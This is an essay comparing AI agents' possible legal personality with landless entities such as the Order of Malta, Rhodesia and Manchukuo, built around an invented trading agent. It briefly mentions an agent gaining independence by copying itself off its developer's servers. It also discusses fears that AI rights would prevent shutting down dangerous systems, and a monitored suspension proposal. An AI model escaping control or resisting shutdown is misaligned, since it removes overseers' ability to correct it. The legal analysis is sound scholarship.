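# Legal standing without territory: what the law on landless states and sovereign entities implies for AI agents

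## What it means to have legal standing

Legal standing, taken broadly, is a recognised status in a legal system. An entity that has it can own things, owe things, make binding agreements or answer for harm, and courts and officials will treat those acts as its own. In international law, the body of rules that governs relations between states, most entities with this status are states with land, people and a government, but some are not. The Sovereign Order of Malta, a Catholic order that does medical and relief work, lost its island in 1798 but still exchanges ambassadors with more than a hundred states. Governments in exile have signed treaties from offices in another country's capital. Tuvalu and other low-lying island states may lose their land to the sea but intend to remain states.

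AI agents are a newer kind of entity without territory. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and acts on the world, for example by making contracts or payments, with little human direction. Legislators have begun to debate what legal status, if any, such systems should have, and the law on landless entities may help answer that question.

### An invented agent

Petrel is an imaginary AI agent that a retired engineer in Lisbon set up to sell spare parts for discontinued sewing machines. It finds small workshops in Portugal and Turkey that can make the parts, pays them, and sells the parts to repair shops in Canada, Kenya and Japan. Some of its money is in a payment account in the engineer's name, and the rest is in a cryptocurrency wallet to which only Petrel holds the keys. It rents computing from a cloud provider, which may run it in Ireland one week and in Singapore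 the next. An American AI company owns the model that Petrel uses for reasoning and licenses it by the month. The engineer last gave Petrel instructions about a year ago.

Something close to this already exists. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Luna, an agent that decides on stock, prices and daily operations at a San Francisco shop and hires the staff. The shop opened in April 2026 as an experiment in how much of a retail business AI can manage alone. Unlike Luna, Petrel has no premises, and its business involves half a dozen countries.

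### Natural and juridical persons

A legal person is an entity that a legal system treats as able to hold rights or duties of its own. *AI as Legal Persons*, by Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, traces the word "person" to *persona*, the mask worn by Roman actors. Lawyers adopted the word for the roles a human being could have in law, such as debtor, owner or plaintiff, and later used it for the general ability to have such roles. They now divide legal persons into natural persons, who are human beings, and juridical persons, such as companies, associations and foundations. A foundation is a fund of assets with a stated purpose and a board to pursue it, and unlike a company it has no owners.

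The main use of a juridical person is to keep its affairs separate from those of the people behind it. Talimonchik (2021), in *The Prospects for the Recognition of the International Legal Personality*, gives the classic English example, *Salomon v Salomon* (1897). Salomon had moved his family business into a limited company, and when it failed, its creditors wanted him to pay its debts. He did not have to, because the company was a separate legal person.

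Church lawyers had reached a similar idea much earlier. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) follows tradition in crediting it to Pope Innocent IV, whose commentary of 1250 explained how a monastery could have rights as a *persona ficta*, or artificial person. Because a monastery has no soul, its rights were different in kind from a human being's.

Modern lawyers keep that difference on other grounds. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) argue in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that law creates fictional persons but only recognises natural ones. A court can dissolve a company or look through it to the people behind it, but it may not do anything comparable to a human being, whose basic rights do not depend on anyone finding those rights useful. The three conclude that corporate status cannot develop by degrees into human status, so a corporate form for an AI system would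 not be a first step towards human rights for it. Hoel and Aguirre, by contrast, expect that in practice almost any rights for AI would start a slide that ends with humans losing power. Both could be right, since the first claim is about legal categories and the second is about politics.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (Chesterman, 2020) lists a river in New Zealand, temples in India and the ecosystem of Ecuador as non-human entities with personhood. Alexander and colleagues object that the person is an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river, rather than the river itself. A legislature can create or abolish that organisation, but not the river. This seems correct, and it means that a statute that "made Petrel a person" would create a new entity beside Petrel and would have to say who acts for it. Unlike a river, Petrel might be able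 to act for the new entity itself.

Theories differ on why a state creates such persons. One treats a company as shorthand for its members, and Chesterman thinks this theory fits AI systems worst; Petrel has no members. On the theory closest to what legislatures and courts do, companies are persons because a state has chosen to make them so. Ivanova (2019), in *Legal Personality of Artificial Intelligence under International Law*, quotes a still thinner account, on which "person" in law is an empty slot, like the number one in arithmetic, that anything entering into legal relations can fill. An AI system could easily fill it, so a state could make an AI system a legal person, but this account gives no reason to do so.

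### A bundle of rights and duties

Legal persons can have different sets of rights and duties. Novelli and colleagues contrast two views of legal personality. On the singularist view, an entity is a legal person as soon as it can hold a single right or duty, so animals and trees would count wherever a statute protects them. On the cluster view, or bundle view, personality is a large collection of legal roles, such as making contracts, owning property, starting court proceedings and being liable for one's own wrongs. Adults of sound mind normally have the whole collection, and other persons have part of it. A child is a legal person but needs a guardian to make contracts or go to court. A company can do both through its managers, but it cannot marry, and EU data protection law gives it no rights over its data.

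The bundle view describes the law better, if only because hardly anyone calls a protected tree a person. Chesterman qualifies this view by noting that an entity either has legal personality or does not, but what that personality includes varies. Companies can typically sue and be sued, make contracts, borrow, own property and commit crimes. Even in the United States, which has arguably protected companies most, they do not have the privilege against self-incrimination.

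A legislature can therefore grant the parts separately, but some are nearly useless alone. Chesterman points out that civil liability usually ends in an award of damages, which a defendant that cannot own anything cannot pay. This is a problem for giving Petrel duties and no rights, an attractive arrangement for anyone worried about harm. Liability therefore requires property, and property is not much use without some power to contract. An argument that an agent should be able to pay for the damage it does supports these two or three items in the bundle, but it does not support the rest, such as a vote or a right to go on existing.

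### Three questions under one word

People who ask whether an AI agent "has standing" may be asking about legal personality under one country's law, the right to bring a case, or personality in international law. The answers can differ for the same entity.

Each country decides for itself whom it treats as a person, and other countries mostly accept the result. A 1984 convention among American states, which Talimonchik discusses, classifies a juridical person according to the law of the place where it was organised. Chesterman expects that a state could give an AI system some kind of personality and that other states would probably recognise it. If that is right, Petrel would need only one willing legislature to trade as a person in many countries, but no state has yet tested this prediction.

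Standing to sue is narrower. It is the right to bring a particular claim before a particular court, and it usually requires both legal personality and a stake in the dispute. Personhood for nature is partly a way to avoid the second requirement, because it lets a human act on a river's behalf without showing an injury of their own. Being named in a case does not prove legal personality either. Alexander and colleagues cite *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), in which the casks had no rights. Naming them gave the court authority to decide who owned them, even if the owner was absent or unknown. Someone could bring a case against the contents of Petrel's wallet in much the same way without making Petrel a legal person.

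International legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties under international law and to act on them. A company does not gain it even if every country treats the company as a person under domestic law. Talimonchik argues that only states can confer it on other entities, either by treaty or through custom, meaning a general practice that states follow because they regard it as law. International personality does not guarantee access to a court. The United Nations has it but cannot sue a state at the International Court of Justice, because the Court's statute allows only states to be parties to such cases. Companies can bring complaints to the European Court of Human Rights, although scholars still dispute whether companies are international persons.

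### Subjects of international law

An entity with international legal personality is called a subject of international law. Ivanova credits the philosopher Leibniz with the concept, which he developed in the years after the Peace of Westphalia of 1648. Lawyers needed it because the German princes had gained much of the power of sovereigns and did not fit easily into the existing order.

States remain the main subjects of international law, and Chesterman notes that only they have the full set of rights and duties. International organisations have rights and duties to varying extents. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that the United Nations has the legal personality its tasks require, and added that the subjects of a legal system need not all be alike. Individuals have some rights, chiefly human rights, and some duties, chiefly not to commit international crimes.

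For states there is a standard test. The Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States, which governments of the Americas signed in December 1933, provides in Article 1 that the state "as a person of international law" should possess:

- a permanent population;
- a defined territory;
- government;
- capacity to enter into relations with the other states.

Only American states are parties to the treaty, but lawyers elsewhere use the list as the ordinary definition of a state. They apply it loosely, so a state can be very small (Tuvalu has roughly ten thousand people) or have disputed borders. There is no minimum size. The article does not cover a state that once met all four criteria and then lost one. It also leaves out recognition, which is a state's formal acceptance that another entity has a certain status. Lawyers disagree about whether recognition creates that status or only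 acknowledges it.

Petrel has neither a population nor a territory. One might claim that it has something like a government, since something in it makes decisions. It could also write to a foreign ministry, but the fourth criterion requires legal capacity, not just the ability to send letters. So Petrel is not a candidate for statehood. The criteria are still useful here because each of the landless entities fails at least one and has a legal status anyway.

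### AI agents at the end of 2026

There is no good evidence that any country treats an AI agent as a legal person in its own right. Alexander and colleagues found in 2025 that the law treated AI systems as objects wherever lawmakers or judges had ruled on the matter. The AI Frontiers commentary *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (September 2026) gives the same account of US law, and four US states have barred AI personhood by statute. Current proposals concern companies that an AI agent would manage. Delaware has a draft law for such companies, but according to Quinn it had not reached the legislature by 19 November. Argentina's government has a bill that still requires a human representative, according to Stanciuc's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). Earlier grants of legal status were mostly for show. Saudi Arabia gave "citizenship" to a robot called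 Sophia in 2017. Ivanova took this as a sign that the state was willing to experiment, while Chesterman's *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) classes it as a publicity stunt.

Petrel can still do business. US statutes on electronic transactions already recognize contracts made by software, and Chesterman explains that when the software makes a mistake, the law treats it as an extension of its user, who is bound as if by a slip of the pen. So when Petrel orders two hundred bobbin cases from a workshop, the order very probably creates a contract between the workshop and the engineer. The money in the wallet is probably hers too, although she cannot move it. These are inferences from general rules, and a court might hesitate to apply them to a user who had not looked at the business for a year.

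### Why compare an agent with a landless state

Few writers have asked whether an AI system could be a subject of international law, and most of them compare it with companies and other non-state actors. Talimonchik calls the legal entity (roughly, a company) its closest analogue, and noted in 2021 that scholars of international law had not yet developed approaches to the question. Ivanova compares an AI agent with states, international organisations, individuals, companies and NGOs. She also imagines an international organisation governed by an agent, with a fund from its members to pay claims, but admits that this is hard to picture. *AI and international law* uses inanimate objects, corporations and natural persons as its comparisons. Comparing an agent with submerged islands, exiled governments and the Order of Malta is therefore largely argument by analogy.

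The company is a good model in many ways, but it is a poor guide to how an entity can have legal status without a state's support. A company can do without premises because a state with territory registers it and enforces its contracts. Without a corporate form, Petrel has no state doing this for it. Neither, in the same sense, does a state that has lost its land or an order of knights without an island. In those cases, governments and courts have had to separate legal status from a physical base and decide what keeps the status alive, who may act for the entity, and who pays when it does wrong. The same decisions would come up for Petrel, because its physical base is a set of rented servers that can change overnight.

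The analogy has an obvious weakness. Chesterman observes that the familiar juridical persons are all groups of people, and so are the landless entities. If the sea covers Tuvalu there will still be Tuvaluans, and the Order of Malta has its members. Petrel has customers, suppliers and one engineer who no longer pays attention to it, but no members. Some of the rules that protect landless entities may exist only for the sake of the people who belong to them, and those rules would not protect Petrel.

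## Recognition: is a legal status acknowledged or created?

Island states, exiled governments and the Order of Malta all depend to some extent on whether other states accept their status. International lawyers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether that acceptance acknowledges an existing status or creates one. On the first view, an entity can have the status even while everyone else denies it, whereas on the second it has no status until others grant it. People who disagree about legal personality for AI are having much the same argument, though most don't mention the older one.

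### The declaratory and constitutive views

On the declaratory view, a community that meets the four Montevideo criteria is already a state, and recognition by other states only acknowledges that status. Article 3 of the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933) provides that a state's political existence is "independent of recognition by the other states", and that even before recognition it may defend itself and organise itself as it sees fit. Article 6 adds that recognition is irrevocable, but governments do not treat it that way in practice, and eight UN members have withdrawn their recognition of Kosovo.

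On the constitutive view, recognition creates a state's legal status. The view's nineteenth-century supporters reasoned that international law binds a state only with its consent, so a newcomer can have no rights against existing states until they agree to deal with it, even if it already has an army and a flag.

The declaratory and constitutive views lead to different conclusions when states disagree about recognition. About 110 UN members recognise Kosovo, while Serbia claims it as Serbian territory. If the declaratory view is right, one side is mistaken about whether Kosovo is a state, whereas on the constitutive view neither side is mistaken, because Kosovo is a state only in its dealings with the countries that recognise it. The constitutive view would also let a government escape its duties towards a neighbour by declining to recognise it. Governments do not accept this in practice.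 Many of those that refuse to recognise Israel also accuse it of breaking rules on force and occupation that apply to states.

The best-known modern statement of the declaratory view comes from an arbitration committee that the European Community set up in 1991, as Yugoslavia was collapsing. Its members were constitutional judges, and Robert Badinter, a French lawyer, led it. Its first opinion, dated 29 November 1991 in *The Opinions of the Badinter Arbitration Committee* (1992), held that the existence of a state is a question of fact and that recognition is purely declaratory. The headnote to the law-report version, *Opinion No.1* (2021), gives the test as a territory and population "subject to an organized political authority". For a federation, the committee also asked whether the federal bodies represented the republics and held real power. It found that Yugoslavia's federal bodies no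 longer did, and concluded that the country was in the process of dissolution.

Less than three weeks later the Community's governments made recognition of the new republics conditional on democracy, human rights and guarantees for minorities. In January 1992 the committee found that Macedonia met the conditions and that Croatia's protection of minorities fell short. The Community recognised Croatia within days but delayed recognising Macedonia because Greece objected to its name. Woźnica (2025) asks whether the committee did more than lend a semi-judicial appearance to what the governments wanted, and argues that its work cannot be understood apart from the politics around it.

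Defenders of the declaratory view can reply that the conditions concerned diplomatic relations, which any government may freely offer or refuse, and did not affect whether Croatia was a state. But the governments presented recognition as admission to the international community, which is hard to reconcile with that reply. Recognition probably matters most in doubtful cases. Vidmar found in a thesis that where a new state after the Cold War was simply a fact, other states normally all recognised it. Chasapis Tassinis (2025), in *Institutional Genealogy as the Foundation for Theorizing International Organizations*, considers both views workable in theory but thinks the declaratory one fits current doctrine and practice better.

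He also quotes James Crawford, author of the standard modern work on the creation of states, to the effect that a state is a fact in the way a treaty is, not in the way a chair is. People who hold the declaratory view agree that a state rests on social facts. A great many people treat a document as their constitution and certain other people as their officials.

### A duty to recognise

Hersch Lauterpacht, a Cambridge lawyer who later became a judge at the International Court of Justice, tried to combine the two views in *Recognition in International Law* (1947). He agreed that an entity gets the full rights of a state only through recognition, but denied that governments may give or refuse it as they please. He argued that because no international body decides whether a claimant meets the criteria, existing states do so on behalf of the international community. They should therefore decide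 on the evidence, as a court would, and they have a duty to recognise a claimant that qualifies. In his view, when states disagree, some of them have misjudged the evidence or broken this duty.

Hardly any government has accepted such a duty. Critics also asked to whom states would owe it, since on Lauterpacht's own account an unrecognised entity does not yet have the rights of a state. Still, he separated the question of whether a status depends on facts from the question of whether somebody must certify those facts before the status has any effect. People tend to confuse the two questions, and the answer to both can be yes.

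### Rhodesia, 1965 to 1979

Rhodesia is the hardest case for the declaratory view. On 11 November 1965 the white minority government of Ian Smith declared the British colony independent to avoid majority rule. It had a defined territory and more than four million inhabitants, and Smith's administration collected taxes, ran courts and commanded an army. It had a good claim to be a state on the usual criteria. The next day the UN Security Council called on all states not to recognise it, and it later imposed binding sanctions. No state ever recognised Rhodesia, including South Africa, which kept it supplied. The regime lasted until the end of 1979, and in April 1980 the country became independent as Zimbabwe.

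On the constitutive view, Rhodesia was not a state because nobody recognised it. Supporters of the declaratory view have to say that the four criteria were incomplete. Crawford argued that by 1965 the right of peoples to self-determination was part of the law, so an entity set up to deny that right to most of its inhabitants did not qualify as a state, however firmly it held the territory. This reconciles the declaratory view with the Rhodesian case, but it makes statehood depend partly on lawfulness, which is easier to dispute than who controls the capital.

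Smith's government stayed in power without recognition. In *Madzimbamuto v Lardner-Burke* (1968) the Privy Council in London, then the highest court of appeal for British colonies, held that its emergency regulations had no legal force and that Smith's officials were unlawfully detaining a man under them, but they continued to detain him.

If states reasoned about AI agents as they did about Rhodesia, practical control would not give an agent a legal status that everyone else refused to recognize. Petrel alone can spend the money in its wallet, but that does not by itself make Petrel the owner. An agent that became independent unlawfully, for example by copying itself off its developer's servers, would have an even weaker claim. No court or legislature has said this about AI, so it is only an analogy.

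### Five conceptions of an international person

Statehood is only one kind of international legal personality. Roland Portmann's *Legal Personality in International Law* (2010) sorts theories of who can have such personality into five conceptions, which Talimonchik lists. The conditions for an AI agent in the right-hand column are inferences from those conceptions.

| Conception | Who is an international person | When an AI agent would be one |
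|---|---|---|
| States-only | States and nobody else | Never, unless it became a state |
| Recognition | States, and any other entity whose personality states accept | When states accepted it, by treaty or by consistent conduct |
| Individualistic | Human beings directly, at least under the most fundamental rules | Only if the reasons for including human beings also covered it |
| Formal | Anyone to whom a rule of international law gives a right or a duty | As soon as one such rule addressed AI agents themselves |
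| Actor | Whoever takes an effective part in international decision-making | When it had that influence in fact |

Petrel meets none of these conditions. Talimonchik uses the recognition conception and describes two ways states might come to accept an AI system. They could give such systems the rights of companies under domestic law until the practice became custom, or they could agree on a status in discussions hosted by international organisations. Rouleau-Dick (2022), in *A Blueprint for Survival*, calls the recognition conception the conventional one and chooses it because it sets a high threshold, which the Order of Malta still meets easily.

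The formal conception is the one under which states might make an AI agent an international person by accident. If a treaty on AI in war required the agents themselves, and not the armies using them, to keep away from hospitals, the agents would be international persons for the purpose of that duty, even if nobody at the negotiations had used the term. Alexander and colleagues mention a proposal to give AI agents legal duties and no rights, and an international version of it would be enough to make them international persons. Negotiators could avoid this by addressing the duty to states, as treaties usually do.

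The actor conception is the least comfortable of the five because it makes standing depend on influence. Petrel, which buys bobbin cases, has none. A very large group of agents that could shift the value of a currency might have a great deal, and would qualify precisely because it was hard to control. The individualistic conception excludes AI agents only if it requires being human. If it instead requires something that humans have, such as the ability to suffer or to answer for one's acts, the question is whether an AI system could have it too.

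### Petrel and the four criteria

Going through the Montevideo criteria one by one shows how much of each is about people.

**Permanent population.** Petrel's customers are residents of other countries who buy sewing-machine parts. The only other candidates are copies of Petrel. It could run forty at once, each dealing with a different workshop, but they would come and go with the workload, so they would hardly be permanent. Relying on them would also be circular, because a state's population consists of persons who belong to it. No legal system treats Petrel's copies as persons, so somebody would have to settle their status before anyone could count them.

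**Defined territory.** The servers are in Ireland and Singapore, belong to the cloud provider and come under Irish and Singaporean law. Petrel could perhaps save up and buy an island through a human representative, but it would then own land inside another state. Rouleau-Dick explains, writing about threatened island nations, that a private purchase does not transfer sovereignty. The other state would have to cede the territory formally, and some states cannot do so even when willing. Norway, for example, considered giving Finland part of a mountain but found that its constitution did not allow it.

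**Government.** A government has authority over the people who live under it. Petrel has no such authority, however consistent its decisions may be. It can refuse to pay a workshop in Turkey, but it cannot tax or regulate the workshop. Its authority covers its own conduct and perhaps that of its copies, which puts it in roughly the same position as a small business.

Crawford thought the capacity to enter into relations with other states was mostly a result of being a state, not a separate test for it. If so, Petrel cannot use this capacity to establish statehood. Lawyers who treat it as a test usually take it to mean independence, and Petrel depends on its licensed model.

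Petrel fails all four criteria for statehood by a wide margin. The Order of Malta also lacks a territory and a population of its own, but states have chosen to deal with it as a sovereign body. For an agent like Petrel, the practical route to any international status would likewise be acceptance by states.

### The same dispute about AI

Within a single legal system, one side of the AI debate would make an AI system a fictional person, like a company. Talimonchik calls such a person a legal fiction and "a conditional subject". The legislature would then decide whether there is a person at all, which is close to the constitutive view of statehood. The other side holds that some future AI systems could be natural persons and that the state would owe them recognition, which resembles the declaratory view.

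In November 2025, Alexander and colleagues compared the two approaches, along with the option of leaving AI systems as objects. They see advantages in the fiction. A legislature would not need to work out what an AI system is, or whether it remains the same one after an update, because it could write the answer into the act of incorporation. It could also choose which rights to include. These rights could be useful in bargaining. Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who study AI safety and AI welfare, offered the chatbot Claude donations to charities of its choice if it disclosed disagreements with its training. An AI system that could hold assets might have more reason to trust such an offer.

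Their objections to the fiction are nevertheless stronger, at least for the advanced systems they have in mind:

- As with the river in New Zealand, the new legal person would not be the AI system itself. They compare a grandfather who incorporates his art-supply shop. He is not identical to the company, but he can run it because he is already a person. An AI system that remained an object could not, in law, even do that.
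- Because a court or legislature can cancel a fictional person's rights, a right against enslavement would protect it very little.
- Some rights, such as liberty and the vote, make no sense for a corporation. If corporations had votes, the people in charge of them would vote several times.

They prefer what UN bodies call legal identity, which is official recognition as a natural person. For humans this usually starts with a birth certificate, and an AI system could have an "existence certificate" instead. The administrative systems already exist, since 175 of the 198 states in a World Bank dataset have national identity systems. The proposal would reserve this status for a small class of future systems and continue to treat today's chatbots as objects.

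Alexander and colleagues base their case for recognizing robots as natural persons on the coherence of the law, not on AI feelings. They expect people to want to marry companion robots, leave them money or set them free, and they think a legal system that classes the robot as an object will become incoherent. Courts would have to decide whether an object can consent to a marriage or take an adopted child on a trip. But a legal system could stay coherent by rejecting every such claim. In many places a person can already leave money for the care of a dog, though the dog is not a legal person. Alexander and colleagues accept that legislatures could ban human-robot marriage but doubt that a ban would last if enough voters wanted it gone. Much of their case for natural personhood depends on this political prediction.

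Fictional personhood would be enough for Petrel, which needs to be able to own stock, make contracts and be sued. Alexander and colleagues concede that a separate fictional person might be adequate if the aim is only to provide somebody to sue. They add that this would often achieve little for current systems, since the companies behind them are already legal persons.

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, suggest that a natural person would need reasoning, autonomy, an identity that persists over time, sentience or consciousness, a robust inclination to act morally, and the ability to make and keep promises. They do not think existing systems qualify, and they do not recommend building any that would.

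Alexander and Simon mainly respond to a worry, raised by Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark, that rights for AI would stop people from shutting down a dangerous system. The problem does not arise for a corporate person, because the state can dissolve it, but a natural person would plausibly have a right to go on existing. They answer that switching a system off while storing its weights (the numbers that training produced) and its current state restricts its liberty, as quarantine does for a human being, but does not end its existence. The law already allows such restrictions if there is a fair procedure. They propose immediate suspension when a monitoring system detects danger, then a hearing at which an appointed agent speaks for the suspended system, and regular reviews afterwards, because a suspension that never ends amounts to deletion.

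The proposal seems legally sound, although it assumes that a dangerous system can be caught in time. Alexander and Simon write that a state can block a natural person's access to rights by refusing legal identity but "cannot unmake personhood". They also leave it to lawmakers to settle the criteria and the procedure. Together, these views apply Lauterpacht's position to machines, in which status depends on facts that an authority has a duty to certify honestly. A statute that bars AI personhood in advance would settle the matter if personhood is a fiction. If Alexander and Simon are right, it would only withhold recognition, much like a registrar refusing to record a birth.

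### No agreed measure

A declaratory theory needs facts that outsiders can check. Foreign ministries can find out who controls a capital city, but nobody can yet find out in a comparable way whether an AI system is conscious or has interests of its own. Alexander and Simon acknowledge that no indicators of this are universally accepted. A system trained on human writing can describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any. So a government could always refuse recognition by saying that the system did not qualify, and nobody could prove it wrong. Even with a legal duty to recognise qualifying systems, governments would in practice grant personhood as they chose.

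Alexander and colleagues take up this objection. They draw on the philosopher David Gunkel, who asks which criteria should count, what they mean and how anyone would detect them, and they add the question of which rights would follow. They first reply that the law can work with a definition that is imperfect and open to revision, as it has for refugees. Between 1949 and 1951 the drafters of the UN Refugee Convention disagreed deeply about whether a refugee had to be fleeing persecution, and about how an official could tell that someone's fear was well founded. They settled on a definition anyway, and officials have applied it for 75 years with the help of a handbook. It left out people fleeing war, which an African convention partly corrected in 1969.

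They also think the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Most philosophers would accept that a being that was both sentient and able to act on moral reasons was a person, even if they disagree about a being with only one of these traits. Many rival theories of consciousness have compatible indicators, so a system could satisfy most of them at once. Detection may be easier than in an asylum case, because engineers design an AI system's architecture and can check it against the theories, whereas an official cannot directly observe an applicant's fear.

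The refugee comparison is a good answer to the complaint that the concept is too vague to legislate, but it does not quite answer the complaint about evidence. An asylum officer may doubt an applicant's story but not the applicant's capacity for fear, and that capacity is what is in dispute with an AI system. Checking the architecture helps only if consciousness is a matter of architecture. Alexander and Simon report that some experts consider consciousness a biological process, and on that view a system could meet every indicator and still feel nothing.

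The consequences of a mistake also differ between the two kinds of personhood. A legislature that regretted incorporating an AI system could dissolve the company. If it had recognised the system as a natural person, it would have to declare that the system had never been a person, and modern human rights law exists partly to stop states from doing that to people. Refusing to recognise a system that did qualify could be as bad or worse, since its owner could still delete or sell it. This uncertainty is a reason for the law to give AI systems some limited protection before it settles what they are, as it does for animals without calling them persons. It is a weaker reason for granting full personhood.

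Some cases can be decided without a theory of consciousness. Alexander and Simon suggest that a lasting identity might be easiest to certify in a robot that keeps its memory and does all its thinking on its own hardware, and that cannot be backed up. Petrel reasons with a licensed model that also serves many other customers and runs on whatever machines the provider has free. It would probably fail the identity requirement, so no one would have to determine whether it feels anything.

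### A person in one country and property in another

Countries may well reach different answers on AI personhood. Alexander and colleagues contrast the robot Sophia's Saudi citizenship, whose legal effect is unclear, with Utah's 2024 law ruling out AI personhood. Such differences would cause serious trouble if the status were natural personhood, but only modest trouble if it were fictional personhood, because countries are used to recognizing each other's companies.

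Suppose that Portugal had recognised Petrel as a natural person while Canada and Singapore treated it as software. Under Portuguese law, Petrel would own the money in the wallet. A repair shop in Toronto that had received the wrong parts could still sue the engineer, because a Canadian court would treat her as the trader. She might lose a judgment over a business that, in her own country, belonged to Petrel. If the cloud provider in Singapore wiped Petrel's files over an unpaid bill, it would have ended a person's existence under Portuguese law but only deleted data under Singaporean law.

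Alexander and colleagues draw on the precedent of slavery. When England and some American states had abolished it and other states had not, the same human being could be a person on one side of a border and property on the other, and courts had to decide what happened when he crossed. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the US Supreme Court refused to treat Scott as free although he had lived where slavery was illegal, and the ruling helped bring on the Civil War. The comparison is imperfect because the personhood of any AI system is in real doubt, as Scott's humanity never was. But the legal mechanism would be the same, and Petrel can cross a border in seconds without deciding to.

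International law has ways of working around this kind of disagreement about states. More than fifty governments keep unofficial missions in Taiwan, most of them without recognising it. In 1971 the International Court of Justice told states to treat South Africa's rule over Namibia as illegal, but it made an exception for acts such as registering births and marriages, because ignoring those would hurt the inhabitants. A Canadian court could similarly enforce a contract for bobbin cases without ruling on what Petrel is, though it would do so to protect the workshop and the repair shop, whereas the International Court made its exception for the sake of Namibians.

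Deletion is harder to work around, because a provider is either free to erase an agent or not. Storage comes closest to a compromise. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and a country that regarded agents as property could still require providers to archive them before deleting them. For an agent like Petrel, the archive would have to include its memory and records as well as the model. Alexander and colleagues would prefer a registration process under UN guidance, since no world court has general authority over who counts as a person. Without such a process or court, an agent's legal protection would depend on where its provider was running it at the time.

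## Independence and identity: what would hold the status?

A provider that can move, alter or erase an agent would have enough control over it to defeat most claims to statehood. The Montevideo list does not mention independence, but Crawford made it the central criterion in *The Creation of States in International Law*. Independence means freedom from another's legal authority and practical control.

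Green (2022), in *The Creation of States as a Cardinal Point*, calls political independence an "antecedent" of statehood in Crawford's account, a condition that has to hold before the legal status can attach. Bavaria shows why Crawford gave independence that place. It has thirteen million people, a clear border, a parliament and a police force, and with the federal government's consent it can even sign treaties. It is still not a state in international law, because German federal law stands above its own. A province can meet all the other criteria for statehood, so independence has to settle whether it is a separate entity at all.

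### Formal and actual independence

Crawford distinguished two kinds of independence. An entity has formal independence if the power to govern belongs in law to its own authorities. It has actual independence if those authorities have at least a minimum of real governing power.

The classic account of formal independence comes from a dispute over Austria. The peace treaty after the First World War barred Austria from giving up its independence without the consent of the Council of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN. In 1931 Austria planned a customs union with Germany, and the Permanent Court of International Justice had to advise on whether this was allowed. In *Individual Opinion by M. Anzilotti*, the Italian judge Dionisio Anzilotti defined an independent state as one that has over it "no other authority than that of international law". He added that neither treaty obligations,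 however burdensome, nor practical dependence on another country reduces a state's independence. In his view, a state is dependent only if another state can legally impose its will on it.

This test is easy to apply, but a strong state can easily evade it by setting up a government that formally answers to nobody and running it through advisers. The Court gave its opinion on 5 September 1931. Less than two weeks later, the Japanese army began occupying Manchuria, which led to a government of this kind.

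Crawford therefore asked for more proof of independence in some cases than in others. If the previous sovereign had lawfully handed over power, formal independence was normally enough, even for a weak state. The Congo became a state in 1960 when Belgium granted it independence, although the Congolese government soon lost control of much of the country. If an entity had come into being unlawfully, for instance under foreign occupation, he wanted strong evidence that it was independent in fact.

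### Manchukuo and Transkei

On 18 September 1931, an explosion damaged a Japanese-owned railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China. Historians now hold that Japanese officers set it off. The Japanese army used it as a pretext to occupy the region, and in March 1932 a new state called Manchukuo appeared there. It had about thirty million people, ministries and a flag, and its head was Puyi, the last emperor of China.

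The League sent a commission under the British Earl of Lytton. Its 1932 report, quoted that year in Time's *Japan China Five Wise Westerners*, found that Manchukuo could not have come into being without Japanese troops and officials, and that no "genuine and spontaneous independence movement" had produced it. The commission also found that Chinese ministers headed the departments while Japanese officials and advisers held most of the power. The League followed the report's advice and refused to recognise Manchukuo, according to the Library of Congress. Japan had also broken its promises not to use force, but Manchukuo's lack of independence was a large part of the case against recognition.

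Transkei was a territory that South Africa's apartheid government had set aside for Xhosa-speaking Black South Africans. South Africa declared it independent on 26 October 1976 under an act of its own parliament, so Transkei formally had a better claim than Manchukuo. On the same day, the UN General Assembly voted 134 to 0, with one abstention, to reject the independence as invalid and tell governments to have no dealings with the territory (*The so-called independent Transkei and other bantustans*, 1976).

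Lawyers often cite Transkei as another puppet state, and it did depend heavily on South Africa, which paid for most of its budget. In 1978 it broke off diplomatic relations with South Africa over a land dispute but kept taking the money. The resolution, however, objected to apartheid, white minority rule and the break-up of South Africa's territory, and did not rest on dependence. Lesotho lies entirely inside South Africa and also relies on it for much of its revenue, yet nobody disputes that Lesotho is a state. The better explanation is that states refuse statehood to entities whose creation breaks a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that no state may opt out of it. *Unilateral Non-Colonial Secession and the Criteria for Statehood in International Law* (Anderson, 2015) explains many failed secessions this way. Crawford explained Rhodesia in much the same way, and wrote that international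 law could not protect self-determination or human rights if effective control were the only basis for statehood.

Manchukuo is therefore the clearer test of independence. Germany, Italy and several other governments eventually recognised it, but lawyers still describe it as a puppet state. This fits Finck's argument that recognition can make up for weak control over land and people but not for a lack of independence.

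### How independent is Petrel?

Petrel has no formal independence. The engineer may switch it off, sell the business or give it new instructions at any time, and the law will treat any of these as her dealing with her own property.

Petrel's actual independence is harder to judge, because companies control it in several ways that have different parallels among states. The cloud provider can stop hosting it, and the AI company can stop renewing the licence. Petrel depends on them for supply, like a country that gets all its gas through a neighbour's pipeline. Such a country is vulnerable but still independent. The AI company also trained the model, which shaped how Petrel makes decisions before Petrel existed. That alone should not count against its independence either. Many former British colonies started out under constitutions that the parliament in London had written, and they were independent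 because London could no longer change them.

Model updates are the main difficulty. Suppose the AI company replaces the model in May with a version that is more cautious about small suppliers, and Petrel drops half its workshops. Nobody consulted Petrel about the update, and it could not have refused. This is a little like having foreign advisers in a state's ministries, except that the company gave no order about sewing-machine parts and has probably never heard of Petrel. In the puppet states that international lawyers have studied, somebody was using the control they had; there is no good precedent for control that is complete but unused.

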